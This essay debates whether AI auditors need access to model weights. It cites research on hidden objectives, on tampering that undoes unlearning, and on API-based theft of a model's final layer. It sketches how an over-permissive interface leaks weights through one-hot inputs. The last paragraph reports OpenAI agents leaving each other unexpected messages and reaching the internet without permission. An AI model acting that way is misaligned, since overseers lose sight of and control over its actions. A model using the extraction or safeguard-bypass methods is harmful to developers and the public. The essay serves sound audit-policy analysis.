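Stephen Casper, one of the MIT researchers who criticised Stable Diffusion's release, has since argued for giving auditors much deeper access to models. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out that most outside audits of leading models had relied on sending prompts and reading the answers. Such an auditor can show that a model does something dangerous, but can't be confident that it never would, because there are too many possible prompts to try.

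Auditors can run stronger tests if they have access to the model's internal workings. They can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the chance of a harmful answer, which lets them find a prompt that gets past the safeguards much faster than by guessing. They can also look for signs of what the model represents internally, or train it a little further to see whether a dangerous ability has been hidden rather than removed.

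Later experiments mostly support this argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only send prompts failed. The result doesn't show how much the weights helped, because the successful teams also had the data.

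*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), by Che, Casper and colleagues, tested models that had been trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. The researchers could undo even the best unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. An auditor who could only send prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The finding matters most for models whose weights might leak, since anyone with a leaked copy can retrain it the same way.

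The case against sharing weights is that every additional holder is another possible source of a leak. RAND advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. Even a trustworthy audit firm may have weaker security than the developer, which could make it easier for a foreign government to break into.

Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a risk but argue that auditors can run these tests without taking a copy of the file. Auditors could work through an interface that runs their code on the developer's machines, or visit a secure site. Contracts could require the kind of confidentiality that financial auditors already accept.

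An interface that allows too much access can still reveal the weights. Many of a model's layers multiply a list of input numbers by a grid of weights. If an auditor can choose the input to such a layer, they can set the first number to 1 and all the others to 0, and the output will be the first column of the grid. Moving the 1 to each of the other positions in turn reveals the remaining columns. For a layer with 8,192 inputs, this takes 8,192 requests, which a program could send in minutes.

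Even an ordinary API can leak part of a model's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes recovering the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 by sending carefully chosen requests. The final layer is a small part of each model, and developers changed their interfaces to block the method. A developer that offers deeper access would similarly have to limit how many internal values an auditor can take away, which slows some research.

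The earlier leaks give some support to both sides. RAND cited the leaks of Mistral's model and LLaMA as evidence that such losses are irreversible, and Solaiman used the Stable Diffusion leak to argue for guarding against leaks in staged releases. But in these cases, outsiders had received the files or could download them. The leaks are a good reason not to email weights to hundreds of academics, but they provide little evidence about auditors who use tools on the developer's own machines. None of the leaks is known to have come from an auditor.

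Auditing on the developer's terms is limited because the developer decides what the auditors see. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, its agents had begun leaving each other unexpected messages and had reached the internet without permission in May. A copy of the weights would not have let the auditors examine those earlier events, because the evidence was in OpenAI's logs.
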